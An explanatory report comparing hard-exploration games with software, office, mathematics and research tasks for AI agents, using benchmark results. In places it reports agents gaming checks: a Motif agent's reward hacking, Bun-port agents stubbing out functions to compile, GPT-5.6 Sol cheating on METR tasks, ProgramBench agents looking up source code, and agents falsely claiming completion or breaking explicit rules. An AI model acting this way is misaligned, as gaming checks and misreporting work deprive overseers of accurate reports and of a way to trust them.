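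Agent57 needed enormous amounts of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares a later agent, MEME, with Agent57 trained for 90 billion frames, or about 47 years of play. On Berzerk, where people average 2,630 points, Agent57 scored 614 after a billion frames and 31,565 after 90 billion, while MEME scored 7,003 after 200 million. Within about two years of the first success on the whole collection, the play needed to reach a human-level score had fallen by a factor of hundreds on some games.

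### NetHack and Minecraft

NetHack has held out longer. It is a 1987 dungeon game in which the player must descend some fifty levels, fetch an amulet and get out, while managing health and hunger. The dungeon is new in each game, so an agent can't memorise a route or use a recording of one attempt to prepare for the next. The agent has one life per game, and winning usually takes tens of thousands of moves.

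The NetHack Learning Environment brought NetHack into AI research in 2020. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge competition, programs with hand-written rules beat the trained neural networks, and no entry finished the game. NetHack gives points along the way, so its rewards are less sparse than those in Montezuma's Revenge. But an agent can collect points for a long time without getting much closer to winning.

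Unlike DQN, language models have read about the game. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) tested 14 models on NetHack without training them on it. GPT-5 made 4.64% progress when it could call "skills", pieces of code that carry out several moves, and 1.78% when it had to choose every basic action. It reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with skills and 3% without them. Skills also cut the cost of a game from about $50 to $6. These scores are far from a win, though GPT-5 was a year old by then and newer models may do better. Other tests give the model further help. For example, the instructions in *PRO-LONG* (2026) explain how to answer the game's prompts and advise looking for the stairs down.

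Motif, a method from 2024, trained agents by rewarding what a language model rated as progress. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, describes a test of Motif on a smaller goal, finding a character known as the Oracle. The agent succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of attempts, but it did so by reward hacking. While its character was hallucinating, another creature could look like the Oracle, and the environment's check counted finding that creature as success. The richer reward did still help the agent explore more deeply.

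Minecraft's diamond task, which the MineRL competition posed in 2019, requires a player to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig for rare diamonds. OpenAI's Video PreTraining reached diamonds by 2022 after learning from many recordings of human play. DreamerV3 did so in 2023 without human data, but it received a reward for each of twelve milestones.

### ARC-AGI-3

The newest case held out for months rather than years, although its rules were meant to stop players from preparing for it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys and sometimes a click, and nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The designers kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public finished it on their first try. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

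Random play rarely works here either. The designers aimed for levels that it wins no more than once in 10,000 tries, and required that a million random steps not be enough to win any level after the introductory ones. Introductory levels can be much easier. In one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

The score for each completed level is the number of actions a person takes divided by the number the agent takes, squared, so the overall score isn't a pass rate. A level that takes the agent twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and one that takes five times as many, the official test's limit, earns 4%. Later levels count for more. At the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%.

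A much simpler system scored higher, 12.58%, when it won a preview contest in the summer of 2025, but the two scores aren't comparable because the rules were different. The system used reinforcement learning during play to predict which actions would change the screen. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that the preview allowed up to 96,000 steps per game, which gives a systematic search plenty of time. The final rules penalise such a search heavily.

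Scores then rose quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The September score comes from the standard harness (the software around the model), which is the same for every developer. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

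In the spring, a harness had already raised Opus 4.6's score on one variant of a game from 0% to 97.1%. Researchers at Duke University had built the harness with a few public games in mind, and on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. In July, OpenAI published a post titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, which *DiG-bench* (2026) cites. Part of the early failure therefore came from how the models kept track of what they had seen, which ordinary engineering could fix.

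It is less clear what the models had practised. The official test uses 55 games that the public can't see, and the foundation's policy is to report only systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. A developer could still train on similar home-made games, and outsiders would have trouble telling. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or by design. During one test, a Gemini model correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt never mentioned it.

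Scores on the 25 public games, which have 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026), are even weaker evidence of how agents handle unfamiliar tasks, because anyone can study those games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent named Tycho at 100% on them in July 2026, at a cost of $2,986, but Tycho's makers reported that score themselves.

GPT-6 Astra already had skills from other training, possibly including similar games, and then worked out each new game within a few attempts' worth of moves. DQN had to learn everything about Montezuma's Revenge from the game itself. Astra's score therefore doesn't show that trial and error found its first success quickly.

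### Waiting times

The table gives the year each game became a standard test for AI, often long after people first played it. "Human level" means an average score at or above the human baseline.

| Game | Posed | First score clearly above zero | Human level | Aids used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2013 | 2016 | 2018 | Novelty bonus alone was enough; higher scores used resets, with a demonstration or hand-made features |
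| Pitfall | 2013 | 2018 | 2019 with hand-made features, 2020 without | Resets |
| Minecraft diamond | 2019 | By 2022 | No agreed comparison | Human recordings in 2022; milestone rewards in 2023 |
| NetHack | 2020 | From the start, because points come early | Not reached | Prior knowledge, written skills and playing tips |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | 0.50% at release | 62.7% on the standard harness after six months | Prior knowledge and a harness; practice on similar games unknown |

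These dates depend on how success is defined and tested. Counting a single lucky run would move the date for human-level play on Montezuma's Revenge to 2016, while requiring more, such as reliably finishing the first level, would move it later. On Pitfall, some algorithms scored points earlier than the official record suggests, if tests without sticky controls count.

### Which games people remember

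An estimate of the typical wait based on these games will be too long, because they became famous for being hard to learn. Bellemare and colleagues chose five "hard" games from the 60 available because random exploration works badly on them. On the full set, a standard algorithm without a novelty bonus failed on only 15 of the 60. Most of the other 45 have no history of a long wait, so nobody cites them as evidence about timing.

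A list of games fixed before the outcomes were known is better evidence than one famous game. Burda and colleagues repeat such a list, which they credit to 2016 work by Bellemare and colleagues: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. According to figures in Ecoffet and colleagues' paper, earlier methods had already passed the human average on four of the seven, and Go-Explore passed it on all seven by 2020. But the list leaves out any game that agents had already beaten before 2016.

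Other choices bias the estimate toward shorter waits. Designers pick games that people can finish, and the ARC Prize Foundation rejected games that too few of its testers could solve in about twenty minutes. Tasks that take experts months rarely become benchmarks. NetHack's wait also hasn't ended, so leaving it out of an average, or counting it as six years, would make the typical wait look too short.

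Researchers also put more effort into some games than others. They worked intensely on Montezuma's Revenge for years because it was famous for being hard, and that attention probably shortened the wait. Agents could have kept scoring zero for much longer on an equally hard task that few people worked on.

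## Which software and office tasks resemble those games today?

Atari agents went years without a useful score on Montezuma's Revenge, but researchers could restart the game at will and play it millions of times for very little money. Software and office tasks can be better or worse than the game in several ways. Five questions place a task:

1. How often does one attempt by a current model succeed? Training learns little from a task that almost every attempt fails.
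2. How late does the check come? A test that runs after every change shows the agent an error while it can still fix it.
3. Can anyone check intermediate states? Go-Explore, for example, tracked the room and the keys in hand.
4. Can a developer reset the environment and copy it? If not, a thousand attempts can't start from the same place.
5. What does one attempt cost? If an attempt costs c and the pass rate is P, a success costs c/P on average.

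By these measures, Montezuma's Revenge was hard only because of its low pass rate and late reward.

### Grindability

In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast piece *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that being able to reset and copy a task's environment matters as much as verifiability. He calls a task "grindable" if a developer can run many attempts in parallel on a simulator that behaves the same way each time. Coding is grindable because each of a thousand agents can have an identical copy of the software, but shopping on Amazon is not, because the company would detect and block a thousand automated shoppers.

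Patel's main example is computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs and websites by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The results are often easy to check, such as whether an order went through, yet he thinks progress has been much slower than in coding and mathematics. He attributes this partly to a smaller supply of good visual data in pre-training and to video quickly filling the space models have for input, but he considers the lack of places to practise an underrated reason.

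His remedy is to build clones of Slack, Gmail and other common applications. He thinks this takes too much labour at present, but that computer use will improve quickly once AI can write accurate clones itself. He sees no such remedy for starting a business or winning an election, where an attempt takes months and nobody can rerun it.

### Office work on copied websites

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark released the same month, provides a partial test of this argument. Its 108 computer tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its designers built their own versions of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, and control the state in which each starts. The release includes a virtual machine, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), so researchers can copy the whole environment and start again.

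In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the rules in a PDF, finds the right amounts in receipts and bank records, and recovers missing employee details from an earlier report. A new email can change the task while the agent is working. If the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask a simulated user before submitting the claim.

The designers score the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. If sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026) writes the two headline figures as

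partial score = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

The table compares them for four models at their highest reasoning settings. The last score column follows from the other two.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% | $34 |
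| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% | $22 |

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a similar gap for a different model family. Its largest model fully completed 21.2% of tasks and had a partial score of 53.3%.

Most of the unfinished tasks were much more than one error short of success. If errors fell independently and evenly across 27 checkpoints, an agent that fully completed 20.6% of tasks would have a partial score of about 94%. The actual score was 54.8%, so errors cluster in certain tasks. In one set of runs, Opus 4.7 earned no credit on 31% of tasks.

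Even so, most of these tasks don't resemble Montezuma's Revenge. An average pass rate of 20.6% is far above the 2–3% that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted for training. At $72 per attempt and a 20.6% pass rate, each success costs about $350.

The best score has also more than doubled. By the start of October 2026, Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* listed Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% full completion. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, but that may be a partial score, so it can't safely be compared with the 44.3%. Results can also cover different tasks, as in *RSIAgent*, which uses an 82-task subset that runs offline.

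Patel would expect the rise since June if developers have been training on copied applications, although better general training could also produce it. The way the benchmark was made supports his point about labour, because a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. When the designers asked a language model for ideas, it generated unrealistic files, shallow strings of unrelated operations, and tasks with loopholes in the scoring.

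Resets don't explain why models do so much worse on longer tasks, because the short and long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* use the same kind of copied environment. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any task longer than that. On an older benchmark of much shorter desktop tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%. Grindability looks necessary for large-scale practice, but it does not make a long task easy to complete.

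The longest workflows are the closest office equivalent of the hard games. At Opus 4.8's average price per attempt, 128 attempts at one of them would cost about $9,300. The actual cost would probably be higher, because long tasks use more tokens than average. The zero pass rate on these workflows was measured on a small group of tasks, with models that newer ones have overtaken, so the current rate may be above zero.

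### Complete professional tasks

Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of work, with more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional fields. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), agents use real software on resettable Windows and Linux machines, and a mix of programs and judging models compares the results with hidden reference answers. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 first at 38.2%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%.

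These scores also put the average professional task within reach of training, but they don't show how many tasks have a pass rate near zero. A score of 38% could mean that a model passes each task 38% of the time, or that it always passes 38% of the tasks and never passes the rest. Training would have plenty of mixed groups of passes and failures in the first case and none in the second.

### Two-day software tasks

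The same problem affects the best-known measure of long software tasks, the time horizon. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, times human experts on a set of tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and estimates how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

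METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Suppose that a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one fifth as long as its 50% horizon. Then β is about 0.86, and the curve gives a success rate of 12% at ten times the horizon and 2% at a hundred times.

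This is a much slower fall than the pass-rate formula P = pⁿ gives. If success halved with each additional horizon of work, the rate at ten times the horizon would be 0.1%. One reason for the difference is that METR's curve covers many tasks, and some that take a person a long time are easy for a model. Twelve per cent may therefore mean that a model reliably passes one long task in eight and always fails the rest.

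Self-contained software tasks that take a person a day or two and can be scored automatically no longer resemble Montezuma's Revenge. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, has a 50% horizon (the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time) of "at least 16 hours", or two working days. On tasks of that length, the best models' average pass rate is close to 50%, where the training signal is strongest.

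It is hard to say how far beyond two days this holds. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable because few of its test tasks are that long. Once a model passes most of them, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate falls. This problem remained after METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

Cheating makes the estimates still less certain. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. That range is too wide to show whether the model can do a two-day task or a seven-week one.

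Code that passes the tests may also need more work. METR (2025) examined agent-written code that had passed all the human-written tests, and estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make it fit to merge. The original maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to do the same tasks from the start. METR calls its estimates rough and subjective, and they concern older agents. But they show that a high pass rate on automatic tests can overstate how often an agent finishes the job.

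### Translating Bun

The most impressive long software project of 2026 had checks at almost every step. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. The work took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. His account isn't independent, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

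The agents had the old program as a complete description of what the new one should do, along with Bun's existing tests, which worked unchanged because they were written in TypeScript, not Zig. On one Linux system, the test suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner reports that nobody deleted or skipped any tests to make the new version pass.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for bugs without seeing the writer's reasoning. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first draft took about two days and that none of it compiled. The compiler then produced about 16,000 error messages, by Sumner's count, and the agents used them as a list of jobs. Once the program ran, each failing test became another job. Two days after the first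 run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

Sumner supervised the process closely. He spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude and tried it on three files before running agents on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he read their output and changed their instructions. Early on, agents interfered with one another's work through version-control commands, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, a form of reward hacking. He stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject long justifications for workarounds.

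Even this many tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked in the old version but not in the new one) and says the team has fixed them all. In one case, code that looked the same in both languages ran in Zig but was left out of the finished Rust program.

The project shows that agents can complete a year's worth of work when they get precise feedback throughout. It was one supervised attempt, so it doesn't show how often an agent working alone would succeed. A developer also couldn't easily use the whole project as a single training task, because the tokens cost about $165,000 at public prices and 128 attempts would cost about $21 million. But models already train on small, checkable jobs like fixing the project's failing tests and 16,000 compiler errors.

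### Programs that no model rebuilds

Agents do much worse when they have to recreate a program without seeing its code, even if they can run the original. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) used 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. Each agent received a working copy of the program and its documentation, but no internet access, and had to write source code for a program that behaved the same way. A hidden test suite then compared the two versions.

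None of the nine models fully reproduced any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The median program had 770 tests, so a version that passes 95% of them still fails about 38. Yang, Lieret and colleagues warn against treating the percentage of tests passed as the share of the work done, because one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw.

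This looks much like the early Atari result, with a reliable check at the end and a score of zero. However, zero out of 200 doesn't show that the pass rate is too low for training. If Opus 4.7 made one attempt at each program, it would have about a 5% chance of failing all 200 even with an average pass rate of 1.5%. For a program with that pass rate, 128 attempts would usually include a success.

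The attempts were also quite small. Each had a limit of six hours and 1,000 steps, but GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of 16 calls to the model. Opus 4.7's attempts cost an average of $3.81 per program, and the median program had 8,635 lines of code. That is less than 0.05 cents per line, compared with about 31 cents for the Bun port. More effort might have helped because, although the official tests are hidden, an agent can check intermediate work by running the original program on any input and comparing the output with its own program's.

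GPT-5.5 soon produced the first solution to a ProgramBench task, a small program called cmatrix, according to Snorkel AI's introduction to an interview with Yang. Newer models have been harder to measure. For example, Anthropic's safeguards redirected every ProgramBench prompt meant for Claude Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. In an experiment where agents had internet access, a panel of judging models also flagged cheating on 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models tested, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code.

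In another benchmark, described in *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an agent gets an empty workspace, a requirements document and an exact description of the interfaces. A project counts as solved only if it passes every hidden test. The best of 18 combinations of model and harness solved 15 of 17 projects, and only one project was not solved by any combination.

The two results, zero in May and 88% in September, don't measure progress between those months, because the projects, specifications and models all differ, and 17 projects is a small number. But *Zero2Repo* does show that a pass-or-fail check on a whole codebase doesn't always create a hard-exploration problem. How much the agent has to work out for itself seems to matter as much as the length of the task.

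### New products

In each of these projects, a finished program existed first and somebody derived the tests from it. A company with an idea for a new product has no such program. Its customers may not know what they want until they have used an early version, so nobody can fully specify the product in tests beforehand. If the agent writes its own tests, it can build the same misunderstanding of the product into both the code and the tests, and the code will still pass.

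*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this situation. Its tasks require coding agents to build other agents from a description of what a user needs, and none comes close to meeting those needs. Typical failures include work that fits only the visible examples, code that looks complete but does very little, and false claims to have finished.

Narrow checks are also weak when requirements change over time. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* gives results for SlopCode Bench, on which agents extend their own code as the specification grows. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 69% on the core measure but only 16% on the strict one. A developer who trained on the core tests alone would reward a lot of work that the full tests reject.

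Building new products is therefore hard to train for mainly because the automatic check is missing or incomplete, which more attempts would not fix. The tasks most like the hard games are faithful reconstructions of complex programs and the longest office workflows, where the check is good but success is rare. As in the games, attempts at both can restart from a saved state, though an office attempt costs tens of dollars.

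| Task | Pass rate now | When the check comes | Intermediate checks | Reset and copy | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First key in Montezuma's Revenge | Almost zero for random play | On reaching the key | Room and position, if researchers extract them | Yes | Very little |
| Self-contained software task of up to two days | About 50% on average for the best models | Usually at the end | The agent can run its own tests | Yes | Varies with length |
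| Translation with existing tests (Bun) | One supervised success; rate without supervision unknown | Throughout | Compiler errors and about 60,000 tests | Yes | About $165,000 |
| Program rebuilt from its behaviour (ProgramBench) | Zero at launch; at least one program solved since | After submission | Comparison with the original program | Yes | $0.03 to $27 |
| Codebase from a full specification (Zero2Repo) | 15 of 17 projects for the best system | After submission | The agent can write its own tests | Yes | No comparable figure |
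| New product | No agreed measure of success | Often after release | Only where someone has written tests | The code, but not the customers | Development plus months of use |
| Office workflow, median 1.6 hours (*OSWorld 2.0*) | 44% for the best model | At the end | About 27 checkpoints | Yes, with copied websites | $2 to $76 in June 2026 |
| Office workflow over 163 minutes | Zero in June 2026 | At the end | Checkpoints | Yes, with copied websites | Probably above the average |
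| Professional task (Agents' Last Exam) | 38% for the best model | At the end | Depends on the task | Yes | No comparable figure |

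## Do autonomous research and laboratory science resemble them too?

A research project can take months and still end without a result, so it looks like a harder version of rebuilding a program from scratch. But whether rare success is the main obstacle depends on how somebody checks the result. Research uses four kinds of check:

- A number to improve. The researcher tries to raise a benchmark score or cut the cost of a computation, and a program measures each attempt.
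- A proof. The researcher tries to settle a mathematical question, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the argument.
- Expert judgement. The researcher writes a paper, and specialists decide whether it answers the question.
- A physical experiment. The researcher has an idea about the world and waits for a laboratory to test it.

A proof checker creates a sparse reward in the strict sense, because it is accurate and gives no credit for a near miss. The reward isn't sparse in that sense when the task is to improve a number, because the number ranks failed attempts. Expert judgments and experiments can also distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong.

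### Everyday tasks at an AI company

Much of a research project consists of shorter jobs, and agents already complete many of these. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents finish, without human help, the tasks that the company's researchers give them. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

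The rate also varied widely with the kind of work. The table adds two figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Task | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
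| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

These are estimates from records of real work, not results of a controlled test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, described the method. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the time a person would probably need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may have removed much of the work that is hardest to check. In the September data, a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures come from an updated method and count only success without intervention,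 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

Researchers also changed what they delegated. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. If agents completed 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, increasing the share of routine tasks from 26% to 72% would double the overall rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. But OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level work, which could instead hide some of the improvement.

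Even with these doubts, rare success doesn't seem to be what limits training on this everyday work. At a pass rate of 25%, a group of 16 attempts has a 99% chance of containing both passes and failures. Agents may never complete some of the tasks included in that average, but many of the others should give a training signal.

It is harder to turn a real task into one a model can practise. Patel hoped AI would soon build practice environments itself, but agents' 29% success rate at this suggests they can't yet do it reliably.

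A pass rate that suits training can be too low for a user. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the same OpenAI data to argue that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He puts the figure at Google at about nine minutes. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs at least 80% reliability, but training benefits more from a task that the agent fails half the time.

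### Research with a score

Agents have done well at research when each attempt earns a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, AI agents worked on ten ways a model's behaviour departs from what its developers want, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Public benchmarks already measured these failures. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while keeping most of its general ability.

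The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, to audits over several turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

In this research, as with AlphaEvolve's hexagons, even a method that doesn't work gets a score, so the reward isn't sparse and the agent can tell which of two failed methods to develop further.

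Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to design methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. The researchers had only one attempt, so the gap may partly reflect the agents' advantage of repeated scoring. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests that finding a promising first direction wasn't the difficult part.

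The result applies only to failures that somebody has already defined and measured. Some of the improvement could also be reward hacking, and the tests on other benchmarks and larger models only partly rule that out.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides the clearest case of a check that is sound but that almost no attempt passes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has a website that lists 1,217 mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), of which 652 were still unsolved in August 2026. For a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős, he chose 68 that he considered difficult and important. A person who solved any of these could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal.

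An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that, to prevent cheating, the model works in one sealed environment and a separate program checks the proof in another. That program rejects any proof that changes the statement, redefines a term or assumes what it should prove.

In FrontierMath Erdős, a disproof also counts as a solution, so every problem has one unless neither the statement nor its negation follows from Lean's axioms. Some other sets of open problems ask for an object with certain properties. Such an object may not exist, so repeated failures can't show whether success is rare or impossible. In one such benchmark, 10–40% of the problems have no solution, by its designers' estimate.

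Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes less systematic attempts with the same version of Astra, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

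| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | None | 0 of 172 | |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. Two attempts succeeded, one in 27 hours and the other in 84.

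The repeated attempts show that Astra's success rate varies widely between problems, though it averages 3%. It solves two problems almost every time, three some of the time, and the rest rarely or never. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which would have had less than a one-in-a-billion chance if its success rate were 3% on every problem. A developer who trained on this set would get both passes and failures from very few problems.

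The 172 failures set a rough upper limit on the pass rate for the rest. If all those attempts had the same pass rate and it was above 1.7%, the chance of at least one success would have been at least 95%. The evidence for any single problem is much weaker, because a task with a pass rate of one in three still fails three times in a row 30% of the time. Some of the 56 problems may therefore pass often enough to train on, while others may have a pass rate of one in a million.

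The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, of which the 14 successful ones account for about $4,600, or 2%. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that a solution would cost about $10,000 on average at the benchmark's budget, but that average includes the two problems that Astra solves reliably. At $300 per attempt, 128 attempts at one of the other problems would cost $38,400, and if only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, each success would cost about $3 million on average.

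The score also depends on the spending limit. Epoch initially calculated the cost of Astra's attempts using another model's lower prices, so each attempt could spend well over $500. Astra disproved problem 1 during this run for $405, but Epoch didn't count the solution because it cost more than $300.

Models succeed less often when Lean checks their proofs than they would if an expert read them. A mathematician can cite a known theorem, but a Lean proof must prove it from scratch if nobody has added it to the library. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still score zero. Adamczewski and Bloom also note that their benchmark gives no credit for linking a problem to a famous open one, although mathematicians would value that result.

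Lean can check smaller results along the way, but it can't check whether they lead to the main theorem. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that finding the crucial intermediate results is often much harder than proving them. The main resemblance to Montezuma's Revenge is that an agent can make a valid move at every step without getting closer to the goal.

But by 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI had produced with an internal model and released that month. So the near-zero pass rate of publicly tested models in September did not imply years without progress.

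It is unclear how much of the difference came from a better model and how much from more attempts. AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive mathematical results. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, so outsiders cannot calculate the success rate.

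The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI also withdrew three of its October manuscripts after finding a sign error. When Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs.

### Papers that experts judge

Most research questions have no proof checker. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such questions, taken from two unpublished AI papers. Each paper's authors wrote down its main question, and agents tried to answer it without seeing the original work. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The original authors then reviewed the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent follows the same question as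 the original study.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both papers. The researchers then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, they describe what went wrong.

In an exploration failure, the agent never reaches a good approach, so a longer or more varied search could help. An agent fails in judgement when it has a good approach, or the information to find one, but makes the wrong decision about it. By these definitions, the logs contain more failures of judgement than of exploration.

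The agents proposed directions that the expert reviewers found impressive, but quickly rejected them after tests on poor or artificial data. This is mainly a failure of judgement, because the agents had promising ideas and misread weak evidence as a reason to drop them.

The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed course afterwards. This resembles detachment in the Atari games. A research agent could keep an archive of abandoned ideas, as Go-Explore did with places in the games, but it would also have to judge which ones are worth trying again.

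Both runs ended with less than half of the budget for model use spent and hours left before the deadline, although the agents could see how much remained. This is the clearest example of too little exploration. Better software around the model might fix some of the problem, for example by preventing the agent from finishing early.

Feedback didn't help much either. The agents asked AI reviewers to assess their work, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents added caveats but continued in the same direction. They had the information they needed to fix their work and didn't use it, as in the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced. Kirgis's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become fixed on their first approach.

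The agents also broke explicit rules about the length of the paper, the time to spend exploring and how often to ask for reviews. A program can check whether a paper is too long, so developers can train directly against this kind of error, which is neither an exploration problem nor a subtle failure of judgement.

None of these failures closely resembles random play in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent almost never reached anything worth reinforcing. If the same agents ran a thousand times, they might produce a paper every time but abandon their best idea on the first day.

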